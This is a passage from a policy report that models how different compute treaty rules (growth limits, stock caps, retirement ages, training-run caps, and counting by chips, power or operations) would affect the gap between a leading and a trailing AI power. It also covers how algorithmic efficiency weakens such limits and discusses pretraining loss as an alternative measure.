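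If every chip lasted exactly five years, none of the original chips would be left after five years, and both countries would have five years' worth of identical allowances, or 9 units each. The gap would close unevenly because most of today's chips are very new. If both countries started with the same mix of ages as the world's stock at the end of 2025, few chips would retire in the first three years, and the leader would grow to 13.6 units while the trailing power reached 6.3. After four years they would have 13.2 and 7.9. In the fifth year the leader would lose 6 units, and the two would be equal.

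Even if chips last about five years, assuming that a constant fifth of them are retired each year is therefore too optimistic about the early years of such a rule. The trailing power would have to wait for most of its gains, and the leader would know well in advance when its advantage would end.

### How long accelerators stay in service

Five years is probably too short an estimate of a GPU's lifespan, since the hardware seldom fails. *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli 2026) cites records from the Delta cluster at the supercomputing center NCSA, where 448 Nvidia A100s ran for about two and a half years and 608 H100s for about five months. The operators physically replaced six cards in all, or 0.36 percent a year for the A100s and 0.82 percent a year for the H100s. The H100 figure rests on very little data, but it is far below the 9 percent a year that people often derive from Meta's training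 of Llama 3. Meta was counting interruptions to the job, most of which ended with a restart.

Used chips also hold up well. *DumpsterCluster* (2026) describes a cluster of 128 second-hand V100s, Nvidia GPUs released in 2017. Over a year the cluster had 58 failures, but only one required a new GPU. A chip that one company sells may therefore keep running for someone else, and it would leave the national total only if someone destroyed or exported it.

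However, a chip design with a bad component can wear out much faster than average. The Titan supercomputer at Oak Ridge in Tennessee ran 18,688 GPUs at a time, but the operating data that *SSH-Net* (2026) analyzes cover more than 30,000 over nearly seven years, so Titan's operators must have replaced a large share of them. A country that relied on one domestic chipmaker would be more exposed to this risk than a country with several suppliers.

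The best-known low estimate of a data center GPU's life is one to three years at normal workloads. Tom's Hardware reported it from a post that attributed it to an architect at Alphabet, Google's parent company, whose name the site could not verify. Named executives have described much longer service. As Goedecke notes, Google has said that it runs eight-year-old TPUs at full utilization, and the head of Amazon's cloud business said in February 2026 that it had never retired a server with A100s, which Nvidia introduced in 2020. These companies have an interest in making their hardware look durable, but customers can still rent A100s, which is hard to reconcile with a three-year life.

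Owners normally retire chips because newer ones do more work for the same power and space. According to Zeoli, Google and Microsoft withdrew the K80 from their clouds about seven years after its launch, Microsoft withdrew the V100 after eight, and Google withdrew its last P100s after nine. Chips bought later after a model's launch served for less time, so a typical chip might have lasted six or seven years with its first owner.

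Epoch AI reports shorter lifetimes because it measured how long each chip design remained in use for the largest training runs. For five designs since the V100, the median time from a chip's release to the last frontier model trained on it was 3.9 years, with a range of 2.3 to 4.5. A chip that is no longer used for frontier training can still serve customers. SiliconANGLE describes a sequence in which a chip spends two years on training, two on answering users in real time and two on work that can wait. Under a limit on training hardware alone, a chip might stop counting after four years, but under a limit on installed capacity it would count for the full six or more.

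Company accounts also don't establish how long chips keep running, which is what matters for a treaty that counts compute. Most large tech companies write off their chips over about six years, and the investor Michael Burry argues that this is too slow. *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* (Rajgopal, 2026) points out that a chip can be economically obsolete while still running, so old chips in working order do not prove the accounting right.

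AI chips typically last "only a few years", according to the commentary on a draft treaty at If Anyone Builds It, the website of a book by two of MIRI's leaders. This is part of the commentary's case for accepting fairly free trade in chips. On the evidence above, seven or eight years would be a safer assumption, and the gap under a gross limit is sensitive to the lifespan assumed. This table shows how much of the original 8-unit gap remains.

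| Share of the stock that retires each year | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 20% (average life of 5 years) | 2.6 units | 0.9 units |
| 12.5% (average life of 8 years) | 4.1 units | 2.1 units |
| 1% (breakdowns only) | 7.6 units | 7.2 units |

With breakdowns only, a gross limit is hardly different from a net one.

A gross limit would itself encourage owners to keep chips longer, because scrapping an old chip would not let them add another new one. Under a net limit, owners have a reason to modernize, since scrapping an old chip makes room for a new one of equal performance. Under a gross limit, an owner would keep an old chip until it cost more to run than it earned. Judging by Zeoli's figures, that probably takes a long time. Six years after its launch, an A100 costs about $0.40 an hour in power and space and still rents for between $1.02 and $1.58. Old chips would rent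 for more if a treaty made new ones scarce.

A trailing power that wanted convergence would therefore benefit from asking for a fixed retirement age along with a gross limit. If every chip had to be retired at five years, the two countries would have equal stocks after five years. If the retirement age were eight years, the gap would shrink only from 8 units to just over 7 in the first five years, because so few of today's chips are old, but it would close after eight. Without a fixed retirement age, the speed of convergence depends mostly on how long the leader's companies keep their old chips running.

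### Exempting small stocks from a percentage limit

A percentage limit could also exempt small stocks. Suppose a country may grow by 50 percent or build up to 3 units, whichever allows it more:

C(t+1) ≤ max(1.5 × C(t), 3).

The exemption makes no difference to the leader, which already has 9 units, but it lets the trailing power go straight from 1 unit to 3. If the trailing power does so in the first year, the leader will have 13.5 units by then, 4.5 times as many. After this one jump, the same limit applies to both, so both grow at 50 percent a year and the ratio stays at 4.5 indefinitely.

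The longer the jump takes, the less it narrows the gap. At 50 percent annual growth, the leader triples its stock in about 2.7 years, so if the trailing power takes that long to reach 3 units, the leader will still have nine times as much compute.

A guaranteed minimum increment has a similar effect. If each country may grow by 50 percent or by one unit, whichever is larger, the trailing power has 2 units after a year and the ratio falls to 6.75. In the second year, one unit is 50 percent of its stock, so the guarantee no longer lowers the ratio.

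For the exemption to help a trailing power more, its threshold would have to rise with the leader's stock. A treaty might exempt any country from the percentage limit until it had a third of the leader's compute. If the trailing power could then grow 2.6-fold a year, the world's recent pace, while the leader grew 50 percent a year, it would reach that third in two years. The ratio of the leader's compute to the trailing power's would then stay at 3. The threshold would in effect set the final ratio, and the percentage limit would determine only how fast the two countries grew after reaching it.

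### Whether China could use its allowance

All of these results assume that the trailing power builds as much as the limit allows. Under a 50 percent limit, China could add half a unit in the first year, or 900,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce about 880,000 in 2026, and China has other chipmakers, so building the full first-year allowance looks feasible.

Huawei may not be able to sustain that output. Advanced AI chips need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory that sit beside the processor, and China is only starting to produce it in quantity. Of the 1.5 million chips that Epoch AI expects from Huawei in 2026, about 240,000 use Chinese HBM. Another 750,000 use slower memory, and 430,000 depend mainly on a stockpile of foreign HBM that Epoch AI expects to run out this year. With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei would produce just under 1 million H100-equivalents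 in 2028. If a 50 percent limit took effect at the start of 2027, China's allowance for 2028 would be 1.35 million. Slower memory, smuggled HBM and other Chinese companies could make up part of the shortfall.

An older forecast also suggests that the gap would widen. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) reports a projection by the market research firm IDC that China's AI capacity will grow about 39 percent a year, from 1,037 exaFLOPS (billions of billions of operations per second) at the end of 2025 to 2,782 at the end of 2028. If China kept growing at that rate and the leader grew at the full 50 percent allowed, the ratio of the leader's compute to China's would rise from 9 to about 13 in five years. The forecast was made before Washington agreed to sell H200s to China, so China's actual growth could be higher.

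A shortage of memory would hold China back at first, but by 2030 the treaty could be the tighter limit. In an optimistic case for Chinese memory production, Epoch AI calculates that Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents that year, while China's allowance under the 50 percent limit would be about 3 million. The right to carry forward growth left unused during the shortage would then be valuable to China.

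Imports could close the early shortfall, if the United States permits them. According to IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), the American rule of January 2026 could allow exports of up to one million H200-class chips, enough by themselves to slightly exceed the first year's allowance. A Council on Foreign Relations analysis that opposes loosening the controls estimates that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. American export decisions could thus determine whether China can use much of its treaty allowance before the end of the decade.

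The ratio of the leader's stock to the trailing power's falls in any year when the trailing power's stock grows by a larger percentage. At nine to one, the trailing power's net additions must be more than a ninth of the leader's. The table shows the ratio after five years if the trailing power can add only half a unit a year, about Huawei's current output, and the leader always uses its full allowance. It ignores retirements.

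| Rule | Both use the full allowance | Trailing power adds at most half a unit a year |
|---|---|---|
| 50% growth limit | 9 | 19.5 |
| 50% growth limit, stocks up to 3 units exempt | 4.5 | 19.5 |
| Net increment of 1 unit | 2.3 | 4 |
| Net increment of 4.5 units | 1.3 | 9 |
| Net increment of 14 units | 1.1 | 22.6 |

The exemption for small stocks does not help the country in the right-hand column, which adds half a unit a year and never runs into the limit after the first year. The ranking of the absolute limits reverses between the columns, with the loosest limit bringing a country closest to the leader if it can build as much as it likes, and the tightest doing so if its factories are weak. An equal absolute allowance of 14 units a year would hardly restrain the leader, which would add roughly that much at the recent pace, and the trailing power would fall further behind than under the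 percentage limit.

Counting replacements toward the limit would still help such a country narrow the gap, but not close it. If a fifth of its stock retired each year, installing half a unit a year would sustain a stock of only 2.5 units. A leader that stayed at 9 units would always have at least 3.6 times as much.

The growth limit most favorable to China as it is now would therefore be an absolute one of about a unit a year or less, with replacements counted and a fixed retirement age. A percentage limit would suit China only if the leader's rate were well below its own and it had the chips to reach its higher rate. If Chinese memory production grows as fast as in Epoch AI's optimistic case, within a few years China would gain more from a looser absolute limit, because it could add enough compute to reach it.

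## How do fixed stock caps treat a trailing power?

A fixed cap can keep a trailing power behind or let it catch up, depending on where negotiators set it. This report's calculations assume that the leader starts with 9 units of compute and the trailing power with 1. A freeze keeps the ratio at nine to one for as long as it lasts. An equal ceiling at the leader's present stock eventually produces parity, after about five years if the trailing power's stock grows 50 percent a year. A cap on training runs equalizes the size of the two countries' largest runs but leaves the leader's other advantages intact.

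### Freezes

If both countries keep their stocks at the permitted level, a freeze holds the ratio between them at 9 and the difference at 8 units. Both still have to replace the chips they retire. If a fifth of its stock retires every year, China, the trailing power, needs 360,000 H100-equivalents a year to replace it. Huawei's expected output for 2026 is more than twice that, so China could probably maintain its stock without imports.

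China's position relative to the United States could get worse without a freeze. According to an Institute for Progress estimate cited by the Hudson Institute, Huawei will produce only about 1 to 2 percent as much advanced AI computing capacity as the United States in 2026. To hold the ratio between the two countries' stocks steady, China would need to add one-ninth as much capacity as the United States does, and its other sources of chips probably don't bring it up to that level.

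How much a freeze would hold China back therefore depends on how long it lasts. Somala and Bye expect Huawei to stay about four years behind Nvidia until 2030. They also think China is unlikely to make its own versions of the most advanced lithography machines, which print the circuits on chips, before then. A freeze from 2027 to 2030 would cover years in which China would probably have lost ground anyway. A freeze through the 2030s could stop China just as it became able to catch up.

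A freeze also lets the leader keep doing more computing than the trailing power. If a unit-year is one unit of compute running for a year, then over five years the leader gets 45 unit-years out of its chips and the trailing power gets 5.

### Fixed ratios

If a fixed ratio limits the trailing power to a ninth of the leader's stock, the leader's stock stays nine times as large however fast it grows. If the leader grows 50 percent a year, both stocks are the same as under a 50 percent growth limit. But if the leader slows down, a fixed ratio is harsher on the trailing power, which has to slow down too. Under a growth limit, it could keep growing at 50 percent and narrow the gap.

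A more generous ratio helps only a country that can outgrow the leader. Suppose the treaty lets the trailing power hold a fifth of the leader's stock. If both grow 50 percent a year, the trailing power stays at a ninth and never uses the concession. If it grows 100 percent a year, it reaches a fifth after

ln(9/5) / ln(2/1.5) ≈ 2 years,

and the ratio then stays at 5.

Fixing the ratio of additions works differently. Suppose a treaty extended the American 50 percent rule for H200 exports to all new chips. Once the leader had added x units, the ratio of the stocks would be

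(9 + x) / (1 + x/2).

If a trailing power with a ninth of the leader's stock could add half as much compute as the leader adds, the leader's stock would fall from 9 times the trailing power's to 3.3 times by the time the leader had doubled its stock, and would approach twice in the long run. A trailing power would much prefer this rule to a cap fixed at a ninth of the leader's stock, even though both keep it permanently behind.

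### Equal ceilings

An equal ceiling, K, stops the leader first. If the trailing power starts with one unit and grows at a rate g, it reaches the ceiling after

T = ln(K) / ln(1 + g).

If K is set at the leader's present 9 units, China reaches parity in 3.2 years at 100 percent annual growth and 5.4 years at 50 percent. At 39 percent, the rate in the IDC forecast that Tao reported, it takes 6.7 years. The starting point matters less. Counting the compute that Chinese companies rent abroad, as ChinaTalk does, would give China about 1.6 units, and at 50 percent growth it would reach parity about a year sooner.

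Negotiators might set the ceiling higher to make it easier for the leader to accept. At 18 units, with both countries growing 50 percent a year, the leader arrives after 1.7 years and the trailing power after 7.1. The trailing power's time has two parts:

T = ln(9) / ln(1.5) + ln(18/9) / ln(1.5) = 5.4 + 1.7.

The first part is the time the trailing power needs to grow ninefold, and the second is the time it needs to double once more. Both countries grow at the same rate, so the leader also takes 1.7 years to double and reach the 18-unit ceiling. During that time the ceiling restrains neither country, and the ratio between them stays at 9. When the leader stops at 18 units, the trailing power has 2, which puts it in the same relative position as on the first day of a 9-unit ceiling.

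Each further doubling of the ceiling delays parity by 1.7 years. Even under a ceiling of 90 units, ten times what the leader has now, the trailing power would reach parity in about 11 years if it could sustain 50 percent growth for that long.

If the leader builds faster than the trailing power, the trailing power's growth rate determines how long parity takes. At the recent world pace of 2.6-fold a year, the leader would reach an 18-unit cap in under nine months. If the trailing power grew 50 percent a year, parity would still take 7.1 years, but the ratio of the leader's stock to the trailing power's would first rise to about 13.

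A higher ceiling helps the leader by more than the delay in parity suggests, because the leader also has more compute in the meantime. Doubling the ceiling from 9 units to 18 lengthens the time to parity by less than a third. But the extra computing the leader gets over the trailing power before they draw level rises from 29 unit-years to 78, which is 2.7 times as much.

### When the trailing power cannot fill its headroom

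China might not manage 50 percent growth. If it added only half a unit a year, roughly Huawei's current output, and never retired a chip, it would take 16 years to reach a ceiling of 9 units and 34 years to reach one of 18. After five years the ratio would be 2.6 under the lower ceiling and 5.1 under the higher one. A higher ceiling helps only a country that can produce enough chips to use the extra room, so a trailing power with limited chip production has a strong reason to hold out for a low one.

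China would also have to maintain the stock it built. If chips last eight years on average, keeping 9 units in service would take about 2 million H100-equivalents of replacements every year. Somala and Bye estimate that the Ascend 950, Huawei's flagship chip for 2026, is equivalent to half an H100. China would therefore need about four million of them a year, well over twice the number of chips Huawei is expected to produce in 2026.

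Importing chips could help China reach the ceiling sooner. Three million H200s, the quantity the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* considers, would add about 1.7 units and bring China to 2.7. At 50 percent annual growth, it would then reach a ceiling of 9 units in three years instead of 5.4. The leader could therefore agree to an equal ceiling and still delay parity for years by refusing to sell chips.

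China might also choose to buy less than it could. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* reports that Beijing approved some H200 imports but attached conditions and limits meant to keep China moving toward technological self-reliance. A government that wants its own chip industry may prefer to fill the room under its cap slowly with domestic chips, even if that delays parity.

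### Caps on training runs

MIRI's draft treaty limits each training run to 10^24 operations. Such a cap can equalize the size of countries' training runs but little else. About 40 H100s running at 40 percent of peak speed could perform that many operations in a year, so any country with a few dozen good chips and enough time can reach the cap. The United States and China are both far beyond it. Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia could do such a run in a little over three hours.

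Both countries already do training runs that the cap would prohibit. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, took 3 × 10^24 operations to train, three times the limit. Grok 4, a US model, took about 500 times the limit. The leader would have to shrink its largest runs more, and the largest legal run would be the same size in both countries from the first day.

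Existing models would be exempt, and Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 above the threshold in mid-2025. Developers could modify them only with training runs of up to 10^23 operations. The draft estimates that the nearest Chinese company is about six months behind the American frontier. A cap that stopped new training but left old models in service would preserve some of that lead, although Chinese developers could use any American models whose weights were public.

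The leader would also keep all of its chips. If each country used its whole stock for training runs at the limit, the trailing power could complete about 125 a day and the leader about 1,100. In practice, the MIRI draft would allow far fewer, because inspectors from both countries would have to approve each run in writing at the site where it took place. Either country could refuse, so China would gain a veto over medium-sized American training runs, which it could not get by adding compute.

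A cap without MIRI's other restrictions would leave more room for the leader. Downing (2026) reported in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that the company spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, most of it on research and development and less than a third on serving customers. Research includes many experiments much smaller than a final training run, and a per-run cap would permit any that stayed below the threshold.

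How much would nine times as many experiments be worth? Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ (research labor)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45.

A country with equal labor and nine times the compute would make progress 9^0.45, or about 2.7, times as fast. If AI systems do the research, labor grows with compute too. The exponents on labor and compute add up to one, so a country with nine times as much of both would make progress nine times as fast. These figures depend heavily on the exponents and assume that each country devotes the same share of its compute to research.

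*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* suggests that the leader's advantage would be smaller. The 2025 study calculated what fraction of a catalog of algorithmic innovations fell below various limits on compute. It concluded that compute caps alone would be unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that American export controls were unlikely to slow it much in rival states. If so, a trailing power could keep finding better algorithms with its one unit of compute, and the leader's other eight would matter more for running AI than for improving it.

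Having more compute to run AI is already a large advantage. Parrack argues that with equally good models, the United States could put several AI defenders against every Chinese AI attacker and still outnumber China everywhere else. MIRI's cap would not change that. A treaty could reduce the advantage by limiting the total operations a country performs in a year, but that would work much like a cap on installed capacity, and negotiators would again have to choose between freezing current levels and setting the same limit for both countries.

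The level of a per-run cap also determines which country it restrains. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements, four of which prohibit training above a threshold. The threshold is 10^24 operations in one, 10^25 in another, and 10^27 in the other two. Colossus 2 could complete a run of 10^27 operations in about ten days, and Huawei's site would need four and a half months, which is slow but feasible. At 10^28, Colossus 2 would take about three months and Huawei's site nearly four years, so the cap would restrain American developers while Chinese developers were still building the capacity to reach it.

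A cap at 10^27 might restrain few developers in either country. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in December that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 had used less than 10^26 operations (*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan 2026). A reply to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, pointed out that the largest models could still have used more. Huawei's site could perform 10^26 operations in two weeks, so the size of the final run is probably not what keeps Chinese developers behind.

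A rule that restrained only the leader might suit a trailing power better than any equal limit. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a scenario in which an American company builds a system that can do almost all remote work, and China threatens war if development continues. The two governments then make a mostly one-sided agreement. Inspectors concentrate on the United States because China has too little compute to need much monitoring, and China might receive the previous generation of models or a share of the economic gains. China gets these terms by threatening war, and it could not count on them in an ordinary negotiation.

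### The rules compared

Under every rule in the table, the leading power starts with 9 units and the trailing power with 1. Under the growth limits, both countries use their full allowance. The other rules don't set a pace of construction, so both countries grow 50 percent a year where allowed, except in the row where the trailing power adds half a unit. Retirements matter only under the gross additions limits. In the first of those rows, a fifth of each stock retires every year. In the second, every chip retires at five years, and today's chips are assumed to be as new as the world's chips were at the end of 2025. Differences are in units, and parity means equal installed capacity.

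| Rule | Ratio, year 5 | Difference, year 5 | Ratio, year 10 | Difference, year 10 | Parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze | 9 | 8 | 9 | 8 | never |
| Fixed ratio of one ninth | 9 | 61 | 9 | 461 | never |
| Equal ceiling of 9 units | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1 | 0 | 5.4 years |
| Equal ceiling of 18 units | 2.4 | 10.4 | 1 | 0 | 7.1 years |
| Equal ceiling of 9 units, trailing power adds half a unit a year | 2.6 | 5.5 | 1.5 | 3 | 16 years |
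| Cap per training run only | 9 | 61 | 9 | 461 | never, but largest runs equal at once under a low cap |
| 50% growth limit | 9 | 61 | 9 | 461 | never |
| 50% growth limit, stocks up to 3 units exempt | 4.5 | 53 | 4.5 | 404 | never |
| Growth limits of 25% for the leader and 100% for the trailing power, equal after parity | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 4.7 years |
| Net increment of 1 unit | 2.3 | 8 | 1.7 | 8 | never |
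| Gross additions of 1.8 units, a fifth retires each year | 1.4 | 2.6 | 1.1 | 0.9 | approached, never reached |
| Gross additions of 1.8 units, chips retire at five years | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 5 years |

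## What should be counted as chips and algorithms improve?

A compute limit restricts operations only if it is set in operations. If it is set in chips or electric power, a country can keep raising its capacity by replacing old hardware with new, and the country with better chips gains more. Better algorithms weaken all of these limits, because each year developers need fewer operations to train an equally capable model. At the rate researchers have estimated, each country's useful compute could still grow sixfold a year under a freeze on chips. The figures below are this report's own calculations and again start from 9 units for the leader and 1 for the trailing power.

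### Replacing old chips under a cap

A treaty could count a country's chips, the operations they perform per second, their memory bandwidth (how fast they move data between memory and processor) or the power they draw. Instead of the stock, it could count the operations in each training run.

Suppose both countries replace every chip they own with a newer model after a freeze takes effect. Suppose also that the new chip performs three times as many operations per second as the old one, has twice the memory bandwidth and uses 1.5 times as much power. The table shows each country's resulting stock in operations per second.

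| What the freeze counts | New chips allowed for every six old ones | Leader | Trailing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 6 | 27 | 3 |
| Electric power | 4 | 18 | 2 |
| Memory bandwidth | 3 | 13.5 | 1.5 |
| Operations per second | 2 | 9 | 1 |

Under the freeze on power, replacing six old chips with four new ones doubles computing capacity, because the four new chips draw as much power as the six old ones and do the work of twelve old ones.

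A freeze on chips or power would also speed up replacement. Owners might otherwise keep a chip for seven or eight years, but under such a freeze they could add capacity only by replacing working chips with better ones. Under a freeze on computing operations, a new chip would save them electricity and space but add no capacity.

The ratio stays at 9 in every row because both countries buy equally good replacements. If the leader's new chips triple its operations and the trailing power's only double them, a freeze on the number of chips leaves the leader with 27 units and the trailing power with 2. An equal ceiling on the number of chips has the same weakness, because chips differ in performance. Google's TPUv7 counts as 2.3 H100s and Huawei's Ascend 950 as half of one. If the ceiling were ten million chips, and the United States reached it with TPUv7s and China with Ascend 950s, the United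 States would have 4.6 times China's capacity.

A country with less efficient chips should ask for a limit on operations per second, because the treaty would then let it install more chips to make up the difference. China would need 4.6 Ascend 950s, and the electricity to run them, to match one TPUv7. A limit in gigawatts would probably suit the United States better, since Huawei is about four years behind Nvidia and its chips are likely to perform fewer operations per watt.

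China would find it harder to decide whether to favor a ceiling on memory bandwidth. Half of the chips that Epoch AI expects from Huawei in 2026 use slower memory, so such a ceiling would allow more of them. But China's 1.5 million H20s, which count as only 224,000 H100s by operations, would count as more than 1.5 million H100s by bandwidth. Under an equal ceiling, they would take up room that China could otherwise use for faster chips.

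Even "operations per second" needs a definition, because chips work faster on shorter, less precise numbers. Vladimir Nesov, in a reply to backslashN, notes that Nvidia's new Rubin chips do 8-bit arithmetic 4.4 times as fast as 16-bit arithmetic, while older chips usually did it twice as fast. A Rubin is therefore worth 2.2 times as many H100s in 8-bit operations as in 16-bit ones. If the leader's 9 units were all Rubins, a treaty that counted 16-bit operations would count them as only about 4. The United States would therefore want the treaty to count 16-bit operations, while China would want it to count 8-bit ones.

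A cap on the operations in a training run stays just as strict as chips improve, because better chips only finish the run sooner. But such a cap does not count the compute that a model uses after training. Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, describes models that keep improving as they use more compute on a task, well past the most they used per task in training. A developer could train such a model under the cap and then improve its performance by running it on more chips, which favors the leader.

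### Effective compute

Algorithms matter because developers can do more with the same number of operations each year. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) observed that hardware and algorithmic gains multiply. Researchers call the product effective compute, which is a developer's physical compute multiplied by how much more efficient its methods are than those of a base year.

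The best-known recent estimate of the efficiency gain comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. Individual benchmarks soon become too easy, so the paper puts many of them on one scale. It gives each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α, and predicts

score = σ(α × (C − D)),

where σ is an S-shaped curve between 0 and 100 percent. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent. Ho and colleagues fitted this to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks and found that the best models had gained 0.55 units of capability a year, about the distance from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. They then used data on training compute to separate the contribution of bigger training runs from that of better software. According to Epoch AI's summary of the paper, developers need about six times less training compute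 each year to reach the same capability.

If that rate continues under a treaty, effective compute grows as follows, relative to a starting level of 1. In the last column, hardware grows at its recent worldwide rate.

| Years | Freeze | 50% growth limit | No limit (2.6-fold a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 9 | 15.6 |
| 2 | 36 | 81 | 243 |
| 3 | 216 | 729 | 3,796 |

A freeze on the number of chips would still allow about 65 percent of the growth in effective compute, measured in doublings. After three years, a 50 percent growth limit would allow about 3.4 times as much effective compute as a freeze, a much smaller difference than the 216-fold gain that both allow.

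Training caps weaken in the same way. Training Grok 4 took about 500 times as many operations as MIRI's proposed cap of 10^24 would allow. If training efficiency improves sixfold a year, a run at the cap would match Grok 4 about three and a half years after its release, or around the start of 2029. Negotiators could lower the cap each year by the estimated gain in efficiency, but they would have to agree on the estimate every time.

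### Whether efficiency gains depend on compute

The figure of 216 assumes that algorithms would improve just as fast with the chips frozen. But researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, which need compute. In the formula Tadepalli uses, research compute has an exponent of 0.45 and research labor has an exponent of 0.55.

Under that formula, a freeze holds research compute constant, so algorithms keep improving at their present pace instead of accelerating. Without a treaty, research compute growing 2.6-fold a year would be almost 18 times as large after three years, and algorithms would improve 3.6 times as fast with the same labor. To slow progress below today's pace, a treaty would have to cut research compute. Cutting it by a factor of 3.3, as in Dean and Larsen's example of a company that paces itself, would reduce a sixfold annual gain to about 2.8-fold.

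More research labor could instead raise the annual gain, because AI systems now do part of the research. If better models doubled the amount of useful labor while research compute stayed fixed, the annual gain would rise from sixfold to almost 14-fold. The formula also leaves out diminishing returns. If good ideas get harder to find, constant effort yields less each year.

The best evidence on how much AI labor already adds comes from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR used internal data that outsiders seldom see, although Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the assessors found most informative. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and faster growth in training compute could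 not explain the change. METR tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80 percent of the acceleration. The estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how one analyzes the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times if one includes models from other companies.

Tadepalli disputes the 80 percent. If AI made Anthropic's researchers more productive, the company had a strong incentive to buy more compute to test their ideas. Counting that extra compute brings AI's share of the acceleration below half and strengthens the case for limiting research compute. Spending figures loosely fit this account. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, though this covers more than research.

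Efficiency gains may also depend on the size of the training run. Many new methods help a lot in large runs but little in small ones. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example. A company trains a model with 10^25 operations in 2025 and another with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. The second model would have needed 10^26 operations with the old methods, so the gain appears to be about 3.3-fold. But a run of 10^25 operations using the new methods would have matched an old-method run of 2.5 × 10^25, a gain of only 2.5-fold.

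A cap on training runs holds their size fixed, so the smaller number is the relevant one. The gap compounds over time, with three years at 3.3-fold giving a factor of 37 and three years at 2.5-fold giving about 16. Davidson guesses that the distortion is small in the companies' own measurements, which they probably make every few months. It could well be larger in the estimate by Ho and colleagues, which covers several years when training runs grew about fivefold annually.

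*Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) found much slower progress in very small training runs. Patel and Han trained models with each year's public methods and public data from 2019 to 2025, using up to 10^19 operations. Over that period, better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, the total is 44-fold in six years, or a little under twofold a year. The experiment left out everything companies keep secret and everything that happens after pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns to predict text. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that the sixfold figure would hold if training runs were small.

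Sixfold a year is therefore a rough guess about what would happen under a treaty, and the true rate could be higher or lower. If it were threefold, effective compute would grow 27-fold over three years under a freeze and 91-fold under a 50 percent annual growth limit. Algorithms would still contribute more than the permitted growth in chips.

### Models below 10^26 operations

Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models of 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. This is the clearest sign yet of how far efficiency has come. Public estimates of the models' training compute had typically been too high. backslashN reports that the figure includes reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practices tasks and is rewarded for good results. Nesov, who had estimated the compute behind the Opus 4 models from hardware and prices,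 cut his estimate roughly in half, from the equivalent of about 50,000 H100s to 25,000.

For a national stock of chips, 10^26 operations is very little. About 14,500 H100s running at 40 percent of peak speed could perform that many in 100 days, and 14,500 H100s is less than 1 percent of the trailing power's single unit. If efficiency improved sixfold a year, about 2,400 H100s could produce an equally capable model a year later, and about 400 could the year after that.

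California's frontier AI law, SB 53, uses a threshold of 10^26 operations. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish thinks this threshold alone could miss capable models. Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 for large developers. McCandlish expects this to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors because he believes Anthropic trains models more efficiently.

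A treaty cap high enough to allow today's models would therefore restrain very little. A much lower cap would restrain development, but it would have to cover clusters so small that governments might struggle to find them. backslashN makes the same point about Plan A, which calls for publishing new algorithms on the assumption that governments monitor every cluster large enough to use them.

Nesov is less pessimistic, because the most dangerous models may need more compute to train. If Anthropic's Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 operations, and methods found since then have cut the compute needed by a factor of three, training an equivalent model would still take 10^26 operations. I find that only mildly reassuring, since methods might cut it by another factor of three in less than a year.

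### Pretraining loss as a measure

If compute says less and less about capability, a treaty could limit a measure of the models themselves. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposes one. Jakub Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist, and his measure is pretraining loss, which records how badly a model predicts text it has not seen before. For a text of N tokens (words or pieces of words),

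loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(token | earlier tokens),

where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69, and a perfect predictor would have a loss of zero. Perplexity is the same quantity on a different scale, and its logarithm is the loss.

The advantage of limiting loss is that it falls whether a developer uses more compute or better methods in pretraining. A ceiling on operations lets models improve as algorithms do, but a limit on loss would prevent that. Pachocki wants developers to agree on common limits, based on loss and other measurements, and not to cross them until researchers can understand and monitor AI behavior well enough to meet a specific milestone. In the OpenAI figures he published, GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about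 0.76 began to produce major results in mathematics. He expects further transformative capabilities at losses between 0.68 and 0.70.

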